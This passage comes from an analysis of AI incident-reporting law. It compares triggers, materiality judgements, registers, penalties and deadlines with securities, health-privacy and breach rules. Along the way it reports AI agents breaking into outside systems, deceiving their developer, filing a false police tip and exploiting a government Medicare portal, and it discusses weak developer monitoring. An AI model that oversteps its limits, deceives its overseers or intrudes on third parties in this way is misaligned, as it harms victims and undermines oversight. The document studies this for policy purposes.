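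It seems best to combine these methods. A developer could report the first near-miss of each new type promptly and put repeats in the quarterly summary, and the authority could review a random sample to check that they were sorted correctly. German cybersecurity law shows how to exclude the most trivial cases. Its drafters explained that operators needn't report everyday spam or malware that standard antivirus software catches, but that an incident might be significant if it required extra staff or outside help. An AI rule could likewise require only a count, in the quarterly summary, of minor attempts that routine safeguards reliably stop.

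### Whether a duty would discourage testing

Any duty to report what a company finds can discourage it from looking. Under a mandatory near-miss rule, the developers that monitor their agents most closely would have the most paperwork and might look the least safe. Groothuis had a similar worry about people who look for cyber threats.

This objection applies more strongly to near-misses than to incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its own systems, but often only the developer's records would show that an agent had almost escaped. If the developer stopped looking, probably nobody else would find out.

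A law could require developers to monitor for near-misses as well as report them. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, so that outsiders could investigate later. The law could also set a minimum level of monitoring, though a developer could meet that minimum without looking very hard for near-misses.

Authorities can also compare rates instead of totals. Suppose one developer reports 50 near-misses in 10 million monitored tasks, and another reports 5 in 100,000. The first reported ten times as many near-misses, but at a tenth of the rate. Near-misses in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour would need to be counted separately, or the developer that ran the toughest tests would have the worst rate.

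Protection from penalties would help too, and GovAI recommends pilot schemes that offer it in return for candid, early reports. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep testing, since customers don't want agents that ignore their limits. But despite this commercial pressure, developers had not found all of their earlier incidents before the Hugging Face break-in.

Voluntary reporting creates a similar problem, because a company that discloses its near-misses can look worse than a competitor that doesn't. A mandatory rule would at least apply to both. But a mandatory rule without a monitoring requirement could leave authorities knowing less than they do now, so legislators should probably introduce the two together. They could start with the clearest cases, in which an agent tried to get past an important limit and only luck or the last safeguard stopped it.

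## Leaving the judgement to the company

The company is usually the first to decide whether an event meets the reporting trigger, whatever that trigger is. Some laws also make the trigger depend partly on how serious the company thinks the event is. This is called self-assessed materiality, and it is clearest in US securities law but also common in the AI rules.

### The SEC's materiality rule

Since December 2023, US-listed companies have had to publicly disclose any cybersecurity incident they decide is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, took its definition of "material" from a 1976 Supreme Court case. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down* quotes the test, under which information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when investing,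 or if it would have significantly changed the total mix of information available.

This test is about investors, so harm to other people matters only indirectly. Suppose the online shop that lost 40,000 card numbers belongs to a retail group with $20 billion in yearly sales, and the cleanup costs $2 million, or 0.01% of sales. The group could reasonably decide that shareholders wouldn't care, even though every affected customer needs to cancel a card.

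Some companies wanted a numerical threshold for materiality, but the SEC (2023) refused to set one because an incident can be material whatever the size of the financial loss. Companies must also consider damage to their reputation and customer relationships, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. A theft of information might be material because it harms individuals, even if the direct cost is small.

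The rule lets a company give the decision to its board, a committee or one or more officers, as long as they decide "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a committee meeting on purpose and rewriting the incident response policy during an incident to allow more time. Companies should resolve doubts in favour of investors.

### What companies filed

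A company could use this freedom to stay silent, and nobody can count how many did. But in the first months, the SEC's staff noticed a different problem. Companies were reporting incidents they hadn't found to be material.

*Lessons Learned* (2025), a review by the law firm Debevoise, found that 26 companies had used Item 1.05, the part of the SEC's form reserved for material incidents, by the end of 2024. Only seven named a material impact in their first filing, two more did so later, and the other 17 never did. Some of the 17 probably filed to be safe, since a company is unlikely to face a penalty for reporting too much.

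In May 2024 the SEC's staff tried to correct this. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and another part of the form, usually Item 8.01, for the rest. Gerding, who ran the division that reviews company filings, worried that investors would otherwise mistake trivial incidents for serious ones, or the reverse. The statement had no legal force, but companies followed it.

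| Companies filing | Before the May 2024 statement | From the statement to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 (material incidents) | 17 | 9 |
| Item 8.01 (voluntary disclosure) | 6 | 28 |

The correction didn't end the confusion. Peterson (2025) counted seven Item 1.05 filings in the first half of 2025, and in three of them the company said the incident would not have a material impact. compliancehub.wiki (2026), summarising a later Debevoise count, lists 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 2026. The 29 looks too low, because Debevoise and Peterson had together counted 33 filings by mid-2025. Even so, voluntary disclosures seem to have become more common than mandatory ones.

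The staff also questioned companies individually. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it hadn't yet determined whether the theft would materially affect its finances. The staff asked why AT&T had used that item, and rejected its view that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe. Such questioning is useful, but it begins with a filing, so the staff has nothing to ask about when a company privately decides an incident is immaterial and files nothing.

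The SEC had a good reason to discourage doubtful reports, because investors act on them. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found that share prices fell on average after Item 1.05 disclosures. An authority that collects AI incident reports to learn about risks, by contrast, can mark a report as doubtful and wait for more information. An AI rule could therefore copy the separate category for undecided cases without trying to keep the main category small.

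### Enforcement and the rule's present status

The SEC's clearest cases concern companies that made misleading statements. Attackers broke into Flagstar, a bank, in January 2021 and disrupted its online services. On 25 January the bank said it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account details. Flagstar paid a $3.5 million penalty in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

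The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures gave no guidance on how to assess materiality, who should do it or how to document the result. This may be the more useful part of the case for drafters, because an authority can easily check whether a company had a procedure and followed it, but will often struggle to prove that the company's judgement was wrong.

The Flagstar incident happened before the 2023 rule. As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought a case specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to compliancehub.wiki. In the SEC's best-known cybersecurity case, against the software company SolarWinds, a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

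The rule was still in force in September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described it as one of the existing laws that could apply to an AI incident. Its future is less certain. Two SEC commissioners voted against it in 2023 and have since questioned whether the disclosures do any good. In January 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) invited comments on how to stop the SEC's disclosure rules from requiring immaterial information. That review covers the yearly cybersecurity disclosures, but companies report incidents on a separate form. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would not change the cybersecurity rules.

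### HIPAA's presumption and Europe's breach record

American health privacy law started with an approach a bit like the SEC's and then abandoned it. Under the first HIPAA breach rule, from 2009, a hospital had to notify patients only if it judged that the breach posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to them. The Department of Health and Human Services came to think that some organisations were using a much higher threshold than it had intended, and in 2013 it made notification the default.

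The law now presumes that an improper use or disclosure of unsecured patient data is a reportable breach. To avoid notifying anyone, the organisation must show a low probability that the data was compromised, using an assessment that covers at least four factors. Suppose a clinic emails a patient's HIV test result to the wrong doctor. The clinic must consider:

- how sensitive the data is and how easily it identifies the patient
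- who received it (another doctor, who has to keep it confidential, is less worrying than a stranger)
- whether the recipient actually opened it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk, for example by getting a reliable assurance that the doctor deleted it.

The clinic still decides whether to notify the patient, but it now has the burden of proof and must keep the documents for six years. Under the 2009 rule, an investigator who disagreed with a clinic had to argue about how much harm was likely. Since 2013, a clinic that neither notified the patient nor assessed the breach has broken the rule, and the investigator doesn't have to prove any harm. There are a few narrow exceptions.

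A presumption of reporting can still allow exemptions. Kesari found that identity theft reports rose where companies had to give notice even of low-risk breaches, which is a reason to keep some exemption. HIPAA has one, but a company must do some work to use it.

The GDPR also requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they don't report, so that the data protection authority can check their decisions. The record must include the breach's effects and what the organisation did about it. If the online shop decides that a misdirected file poses no risk, it can skip the report but must still write the breach down. The Irish regulator enforced this duty in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately.

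### The Uber breach

The best-known failure of self-assessment happened under laws that left the company little to judge. In November 2016 two hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, saying they had found a serious security hole. They had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including the driving licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. California's list of data that triggers notification had included names with licence numbers since the state's first breach law, so Uber had to notify those drivers.

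Instead, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin and treated the payment as a "bug bounty", a reward for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they hadn't taken any data. Several people at Uber knew about the payment, including the chief executive at the time and an in-house lawyer.

The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan had given sworn testimony ten days before the hackers wrote. Uber told neither the commission nor its drivers about the new breach. The public found out in November 2017, a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over and outside investigators had looked into what happened.

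In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued, among other things, that the agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access. A federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

A clear trigger therefore isn't enough if only the company knows what happened. The trigger did make the failure easy to recognise once the facts came out, because nobody could seriously argue that the law didn't cover licence numbers. A company that hides an AI incident would have a better defence, because it could claim that it had honestly judged the incident to be below the threshold.

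The case is also a poor guide to how often executives will be prosecuted. Sullivan's crimes depended on an existing federal investigation and on a felony by outsiders. If an AI developer decides not to report its own model's behaviour, there may be no such investigation or felony.

### Where the AI rules leave judgement to the developer

The AI rules rarely use the SEC's exact formula, but many of their triggers contain a phrase that only the developer is well placed to apply. The table includes several of these phrases from the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

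| Rule | Phrase | What the developer decides | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | How much an episode raises the chance of a disaster | Very little without the model's transcripts |
| EU AI Act | "serious" harm to property | How much damage counts | The victim's costs |
| H.R. 9477: attempted theft of weights | "credible prospect" of success | Whether the attack could have worked | Some details of the attack, if police or a security firm investigated |
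| H.R. 9477: exception for tests | "not indicative" of behaviour in deployment | Whether customers would see the same behaviour | How the released model behaves in outside tests |
| H.R. 9477: near-misses | "reasonably likely to occur" | Whether luck or its own safeguards prevented harm | Very little without logs and details of the safeguards |

Under the near-miss item, a developer has to report a serious near-miss only if something unrelated to its own safeguards prevented the harm. Suppose a developer accidentally leaves a model's weights on a server that anyone can reach, and notices the mistake a week later, before any outsider has accessed the weights or tried to steal them. It would have to report the mistake only if the near-miss item applied. If it believes its monitoring would have stopped any download, it may well conclude that more than luck prevented a theft and that it has nothing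 to report. Every developer has some reason to think well of its own safeguards, and here that opinion could decide whether the authority learns of the mistake.

Outsiders can check the most when an incident leaves evidence outside the company, as the Hugging Face intrusion did. If the agents had deceived OpenAI without leaving its network, the evidence would have existed only in OpenAI's records.

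METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives some direct evidence of how far a developer's own risk assessment can be relied on. The review covered the part of the report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

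METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have reached the right conclusion but been too confident in the reasons for it.

This is one review of one company, and Anthropic chose to let METR do it. A developer with more to hide might not have agreed. A risk report is also broader than a decision about a single incident, but the state laws' deception category requires a similar judgement, because the developer must estimate how an episode changes the risk of catastrophe. If a careful published assessment had these weaknesses, a quick internal one after an incident probably deserves less trust.

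### When a report is worth making

Suppose a company considers only money. Reporting an incident costs it R, which includes staff time, lawyers and any lost business. If it doesn't report, it faces a probability q that the authority discovers the incident, proves that the company should have reported it, and fines it F. Not reporting therefore costs q × F on average, so the company reports only if q × F is greater than R.

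California's SB 53 has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, about 18 hours' revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year. If q is 0.1, silence costs at most $100,000 on average, so only reports that cost less than that are worth making. A brief, confidential notice might well cost less. But if the company expects a report to lose it a $5 million contract, silence is cheaper even if discovery is certain, because the fine is at most $1 million.

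The federal bill, H.R. 9477, would change this a lot by allowing fines of up to $2 million per violation and treating each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. If an unreported incident counts as a continuing violation, the maximum fine rises with each day the company doesn't report it.

| Rule and length of silence after the deadline | Maximum fine (F) | Reports worth making if q = 0.1 |
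|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Those costing under $100,000 |
| H.R. 9477, 1 day | $2 million | Those costing under $200,000 |
| H.R. 9477, 30 days | $60 million | Those costing under $6 million |
| H.R. 9477, 100 days | $200 million | Those costing under $20 million |
| H.R. 9477, 365 days | $730 million | Those costing under $73 million |

These are upper limits. The Commerce Department would have to consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame and whether it tried in good faith to comply, so real fines would probably be much lower.

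Daily penalties also discourage companies from confessing late. A company that regrets staying silent for 100 days risks a fine of up to $200 million if it owns up. If it stays silent for another 100 days, the maximum fine rises to $400 million, but the chance of paying is only one in ten, so the fine averages at most $40 million. At the maximum rates, confessing becomes cheaper only if the company expects its silence to last more than 1,000 days in total. The department could avoid this by promising much smaller fines to companies that come forward late but voluntarily.

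A vague trigger also lowers q. Suppose the authority has a 20% chance of learning about an unreported incident, and the vague trigger leaves it only a 50% chance of proving that the incident was reportable. Then q is 0.1. A clear trigger might raise the chance of proof to 90%, and q to 0.18. Under SB 53, that would make reports costing up to $180,000 worthwhile without any increase in the fine.

Companies weigh more than fines. Being found out can bring lawsuits and angry customers, and executives will remember what happened to Sullivan. Many staff would want to report a dangerous incident anyway. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident without having settled whether it had to. The calculation matters most when an incident would be damaging to admit and is unlikely to come out, which is also when a legal duty is most needed. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold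 in New York or Illinois has even less reason to report, because its F is zero.

### The reward for not looking

All of this assumes the company knows about the incident. Under H.R. 9477, the duty to report begins when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. A developer that never looks at its agents' logs doesn't know, so it hasn't broken the duty, and F is zero however high the maximum penalty is.

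A larger fine can even make this worse. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $1 million a year and is worth $3 million to it, because the developer can fix faults before customers notice them. The monitoring would uncover ten reportable incidents a year, each costing $400,000 to report, and q is again 0.1.

With a maximum fine of $1 million, hiding an incident costs the developer $100,000 on average, so it hides all ten. Its total cost is $2 million, which is less than the $3 million benefit, so it keeps monitoring. With a maximum fine of $50 million, hiding an incident would cost $5 million on average, and the developer would rather report. But monitoring plus ten reports costs $5 million, which is more than the benefit, so it stops monitoring. The authority gets no reports in either case, and with the larger fine, nobody fixes the faults either.

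HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew about it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. A hospital therefore can't use ignorance as an excuse if it ignored its access logs. An AI rule could adopt the same wording, but "reasonable diligence" is clearer for hospitals because they have established security practices to compare against. For AI agents, an authority would first have to set out what reasonable monitoring includes.

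California's law already does some of this indirectly. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a developer that promises to monitor its agents has to do it. But the developer writes the framework and can choose to promise less monitoring.

### The case for discretion

Companies have good reason to want some freedom of judgement, because they usually understand their systems better than an official does. An official with a fixed list might spend a week on a harmless episode that an engineer could dismiss in ten minutes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law as letting developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management while the state checks their claims.

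Early reports are also often wrong. The SEC proposed that companies decide on materiality "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened this after companies objected that it would push them to draw conclusions from too little information. Debevoise still advises most clients to be careful about disclosing early in an investigation. One company in Debevoise's review blamed a foreign state for an attack and later had to correct this to a criminal group. A developer that rushed to explain why its agents had misbehaved could easily make a similar mistake.

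Another concern is that detailed disclosures could help attackers. Companies raised this with the SEC, which partly agreed and let them leave out technical details that would impede their response to an incident. A report that explained exactly how an AI agent got out of a test environment could be just as useful to people with malicious aims.

These are strong arguments against making companies publish every suspicion and against punishing honest mistakes, but much weaker arguments against keeping records or letting an official read them in confidence. The SEC's experience also suggests that discretion doesn't save companies much trouble, since many were unsure what the rule required and filed reports they didn't have to.

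### Checking the company's judgement

A presumption like HIPAA's would probably be the easiest remedy to add to the AI laws. If an agent deceived its developer or entered an outside system without permission, the law could presume that the incident was reportable. To avoid reporting it, the developer would have to document what limit the agent broke, whether anyone outside was affected, what caused the behaviour and whether other copies of the model were likely to repeat it. A developer that couldn't answer the last two questions would have to report, which is sensible because an incident is more worrying when its cause is unknown.

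These written decisions would be much more useful if the developer had to keep them all in a register, as the GDPR requires for breaches. Suppose a developer decides 200 times in a year not to report, and ten of those decisions are clearly wrong. An official who reads 20 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the ten, and can then ask to see the rest. This would take far less work than reviewing every incident. The developer would also have to start the register before anything went wrong, because a company under investigation has an incentive to describe its past reasoning favourably.

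A register doesn't help if the company leaves incidents out of it or describes them falsely. Uber's paperwork for its payment to the hackers was false. An authority also needs the underlying evidence, such as the agents' transcripts and the records of who read them. H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Department demand records and summon witnesses, but a company can't hand over logs it has deleted, so GovAI's recommendation that the law specify which data developers must preserve is very important. Even complete logs may be hard to interpret without more reliable ways to identify which agent did what, which GovAI also recommends.

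Employees can reveal problems that a company's records don't show. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident and tells the authorities about it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for certain staff and update their boards on its use every quarter.

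Whistleblowers could raise q considerably. If 30 employees know about a hidden incident, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figure could be much lower or higher, but an incident is clearly harder to hide when many people know about it.

California's whistleblower protections have some large gaps. They don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, who may be among the first to see an incident. For example, an outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. The maximum fine for retaliating against an employee is $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations, though the employee can also sue for damages. LawAI also worries that the "catastrophic risk" standard is so high and uncertain that it will deter people from speaking up.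 An employee who thinks the developer failed to report an incident has a similar problem, since it is hard to have reasonable cause to believe a rule was broken when it's unclear what the rule covers. A clearer trigger for reporting would protect whistleblowers as well as help the authority.

For the most serious incidents, someone outside the company should probably examine the evidence, regardless of what the company concluded. California's emergency office judged the Hugging Face incident without the outside investigators' findings, which exist only because OpenAI chose to let them investigate. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation either. It wants governments to require one for sufficiently serious incidents and to check whether the developer then fixes the fault.

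A rule like that would still have to define "sufficiently serious", and if the developer applies the definition, it is still judging its own incidents. A better rule would start an investigation automatically after an event that a victim or an official can also observe, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's systems. The authority could then investigate other cases from the register when the developer's reasons for not reporting seemed weak.

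## Deadlines and when the clock starts

A company that decides for itself whether an incident must be reported can delay the report by taking a long time to decide. How well a deadline prevents this depends on when the clock starts, and legislators can choose from at least four starting points.

Suppose a thief copies the online shop's customer database on day 0. On day 90 an engineer notices an odd transfer in the logs. On day 104 a forensic firm confirms that the thief took the data. The shop's lawyers then argue about what the law requires and conclude on day 118 that the breach is serious enough to report. These four dates mark occurrence, detection, confirmation and decision.

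A deadline that ran from day 0 would be the strictest, but the shop couldn't meet it because it didn't know about the breach for 90 days. Breach rules generally start the clock at one of the later moments. The table gives the last day the shop could report on time under each rule, assuming every rule applied to it.

| Rule | Time limit | Starting point | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, to the authority | 72 hours | Awareness of the breach (day 104) | Day 107 |
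| SEC | Four business days | Decision that the incident is material (day 118) | Day 122 or 124, depending on the weekend |
| California | 30 days | Discovery of the breach (day 104) | Day 134 |
| HIPAA | 60 days | First day the incident is known (day 90) | Day 150 |
| Alabama | 45 days | Decision that a breach occurred and is likely to cause substantial harm (day 118) | Day 163 |

Although the GDPR allows three days and the SEC four, their reports here would be at least 15 days apart. If the lawyers took another month, the SEC deadline would be a month later, with no change to the GDPR's. Some of these starting points are also open to argument. For example, California's "discovery" could mean day 90, which would make its deadline earlier, on day 120.

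### What counts as knowing

European guidance treats an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The organisation can investigate briefly before that point, but it can't postpone awareness by keeping the news from the right people.

Twitter's Irish company, which was responsible for European users' data, reported a breach on 8 January 2019 and said it had learned of it only the day before. But staff at its American parent had recognised a possible breach by 3 January. The Irish regulator decided that the Irish company should have known by then, so the report was late.

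HIPAA allows a generous 60 days but is stricter about when the clock starts. The period begins when the organisation knows of the incident, even if it can't yet tell whether the incident is a reportable breach. It can begin even earlier if the organisation would have known of the incident sooner by exercising reasonable diligence.

CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, starts the clock between detection and confirmation. Companies will have 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe a serious incident has occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom. They don't have to report under CIRCIA until a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026.

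The European Commission wants to extend the GDPR's limit from 72 to 96 hours in its November 2025 package, which would also raise the threshold for reporting. The extra day would help a company that discovers a breach on a Friday, but it matters much less than the definition of awareness, which can change when a report is due by weeks.

### Whether companies report on time

Kesari's estimate for fixed time limits is shaky, but it is still the best evidence that deadlines help. Evidence on whether companies meet their deadlines is patchier, and much of it comes from companies that regulators caught missing them.

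Booking.com learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data through hotels, but did not tell the Dutch regulator until 7 February, 22 days late. The regulator fined it €475,000. Presence Health, an American hospital group, took more than 100 days to report the loss of paper records on 836 patients, and paid $475,000 to settle the case.

Breach reports are often incomplete, whether companies file them quickly or slowly. The British security company Redscan examined 182 breaches reported to the Information Commissioner's Office in the year before the GDPR took effect, when most companies had no 72-hour limit. These companies took three weeks on average to report a breach after discovering it, yet about nine in ten reports lacked important details, such as the effect of the breach. After the GDPR took effect, the office complained that some people reporting breaches didn't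 have their lawyers' permission to tell it anything useful, a problem that more time wouldn't have solved.

Some facts take a long time to establish. Criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, in February 2024. In July the company told the US health department that the breach affected 500 people, a placeholder figure. By October it had raised the figure to 100 million, and the total later passed 190 million. The July report would have badly misled an official who treated 500 as an estimate, but it was still useful because it confirmed that a large health company had lost patient data.

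### Reporting in stages

The usual remedy for incomplete early reports is staged reporting, in which a company sends a short early notice and then fuller reports as it establishes the facts. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is the clearest example.

Suppose a hospital realises at 9 a.m. on a Monday that ransomware has locked its patient records. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it must send an early warning that says whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after it became aware of the incident, it must send a first assessment of the severity and impact, along with any technical traces that could help others recognise the attack. A final report on the likely cause, the damage and what the hospital has done about it is due a month after that. If the attack is still going on then, the hospital sends a progress report instead,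 and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The early warning requires so little information that the hospital can send it while its technicians are still disconnecting computers. NIS2 also sets a deadline for the authority, which should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the hospital asks, advice on limiting the damage.

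DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial companies, sets two deadlines that start at different times. A bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The second limit is meant to stop the bank from gaining time by classifying slowly, but it is weakened by an exception: a bank that classifies the incident as major after the 24 hours have passed gets four hours from then.

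### The AI deadlines

The AI rules use most of the same starting points. None of them counts from when the incident happened.

| Rule | Time limit | Starting point | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Developer discovers the critical safety incident | Optional amendment |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Optional amendment |
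| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Optional amendment |
| All three state laws, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Developer discovers the risk | None required |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days or less; faster if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity occurred | Required as new information emerges |
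| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police for imminent risk | Developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief; for imminent risk, discovers the incident | Amendment possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Developer learns that its model was involved | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
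| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | First report may be incomplete |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois limit as matching New York's and considerably shorter than California's. Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours, but their starting points differ slightly. Under *§ 1422. Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours run either from the developer's determination or from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief. A developer will nearly always have the facts before it makes a determination. If it spends three weeks on legal analysis in between, it could argue that the 72 hours start when the analysis ends. The better reading is that the earlier date applies, but Illinois avoids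 the argument by omitting the determination as a starting point.

California's wording, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, has a similar problem. The reporting section doesn't specify whether a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident when it learns of the event or when it realises that the event qualifies as one.

A vague trigger can delay even a well-drafted deadline. If the Hugging Face break-in was reportable only as deception, OpenAI could argue that its 72 hours began in late August, when the strongest evidence of deception emerged. By then it had known about the break-in itself for five weeks.

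The Code of Practice starts the clock when the developer learns that its own model was involved, a condition that breach laws don't need. A developer can read about an attack in the news for days before connecting it to its agents. Starting the clock at that connection is sensible, provided developers have to keep records that make the connection easy to find.

None of the American rules matches all of NIS2's stages. New York and Illinois require something close to the early notice but no full report afterwards, because amendments are optional. H.R. 9477, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer. It requires supplementary reports, and the developer must report causes and other details only as far as it knows them, but the bill leaves any timetable to the Commerce Department.

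Officials may also struggle to tell whether a report is late. California and New York require their reporting forms to ask when the incident happened, but don't require them to ask when the developer discovered it. H.R. 9477 calls for the discovery date but doesn't expressly call for the date of the incident. An authority needs both dates to check a deadline and to see how well the developer's monitoring works. Bisogni found the same gap in breach letters.

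*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow a separate fine of up to $1 million for each day a report is late, so a report that is 20 days late could cost the developer $20 million. H.R. 9477 would also allow a separate fine for each day. California's maximum fine doesn't grow with the delay, so a developer that has already missed the deadline has less reason to hurry.

### Three delays in 2026

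#### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade actions such as logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

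Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its own account two days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also dates the notification to 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

Hoefer sees at least three different clocks in this episode. The whole delay was 81 days, but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72, so it could have made a report only in the last nine.

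#### The Medicare portal

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the fullest timeline of the Australian case. On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, by making the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page. The model reached four government systems in all. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing its older training and testing records after the Hugging Face break-in.

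OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

OpenAI told the government about the breach 84 days after it happened and just under four weeks after discovering it. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) describes OpenAI as having waited nearly three months, which includes the roughly 58 days before it knew. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

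The government was slow as well. Staff checked the public inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and texts, also found delays in Canberra. OpenAI made delays more likely by writing to a general inbox, but a deadline for the company does little good if the government takes 12 days to follow up.

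#### The Gemini break-ins

Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Unlike the other two delays, this one ended when the public found out rather than when the victims did.

#### What each deadline would have changed

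The next table does not address whether these events were reportable. It assumes that the company would have told the affected organisation at the same time as the authority, though none of these deadlines requires this. It uses 15 August as OpenAI's discovery date.

| Time limit, counted from detection | Philadelphia police (told 7 October) | Services Australia (told 10 September) |
|---|---|---|
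| 72 hours (New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | 1 October, 6 days sooner | 18 August, 23 days sooner |
| 7 days (H.R. 9477) | 5 October, 2 days sooner | 22 August, 19 days sooner |
| Code of Practice (15 days for the tip, 5 for the intrusion) | 13 October, no change | 20 August, 21 days sooner |
| 15 days (California, Article 73) | 13 October, no change | 30 August, 11 days sooner |

Every deadline in the table would have shortened OpenAI's delay, but only if the clock started at detection. OpenAI was waiting for its investigation to finish. If the 72 hours had begun when it ended, the company could have sent the same email on the same day and met the deadline.

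For Philadelphia, even the shortest limit in the table would have cut the total delay only from 81 days to 75. A rule like HIPAA's could have been stricter, even though it allows 60 days. If an authority had decided that reasonable monitoring would have found the tip within a week, by 25 July, the 60 days would have ended on 23 September, five days before Anthropic discovered the tip. Anthropic couldn't have reported something it hadn't found, so the rule would have worked as a penalty for poor monitoring rather than as a deadline.

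These rules require reports to officials, so they would not necessarily have made the Gemini break-ins public any sooner. If Google knew about the break-ins for 55 days before it spoke to the Journal, a 72-hour limit would have required it to tell an authority about 52 days before the public found out, and a 15-day limit about 40 days before.

If the outside laboratory noticed the break-ins before Google did, its knowledge might not have started Google's clock under the American rules, which depend on what the developer knows or has discovered. Under European breach law, too, a company usually counts as aware of a breach only when its contractor tells it, but the contractor must do so without undue delay.

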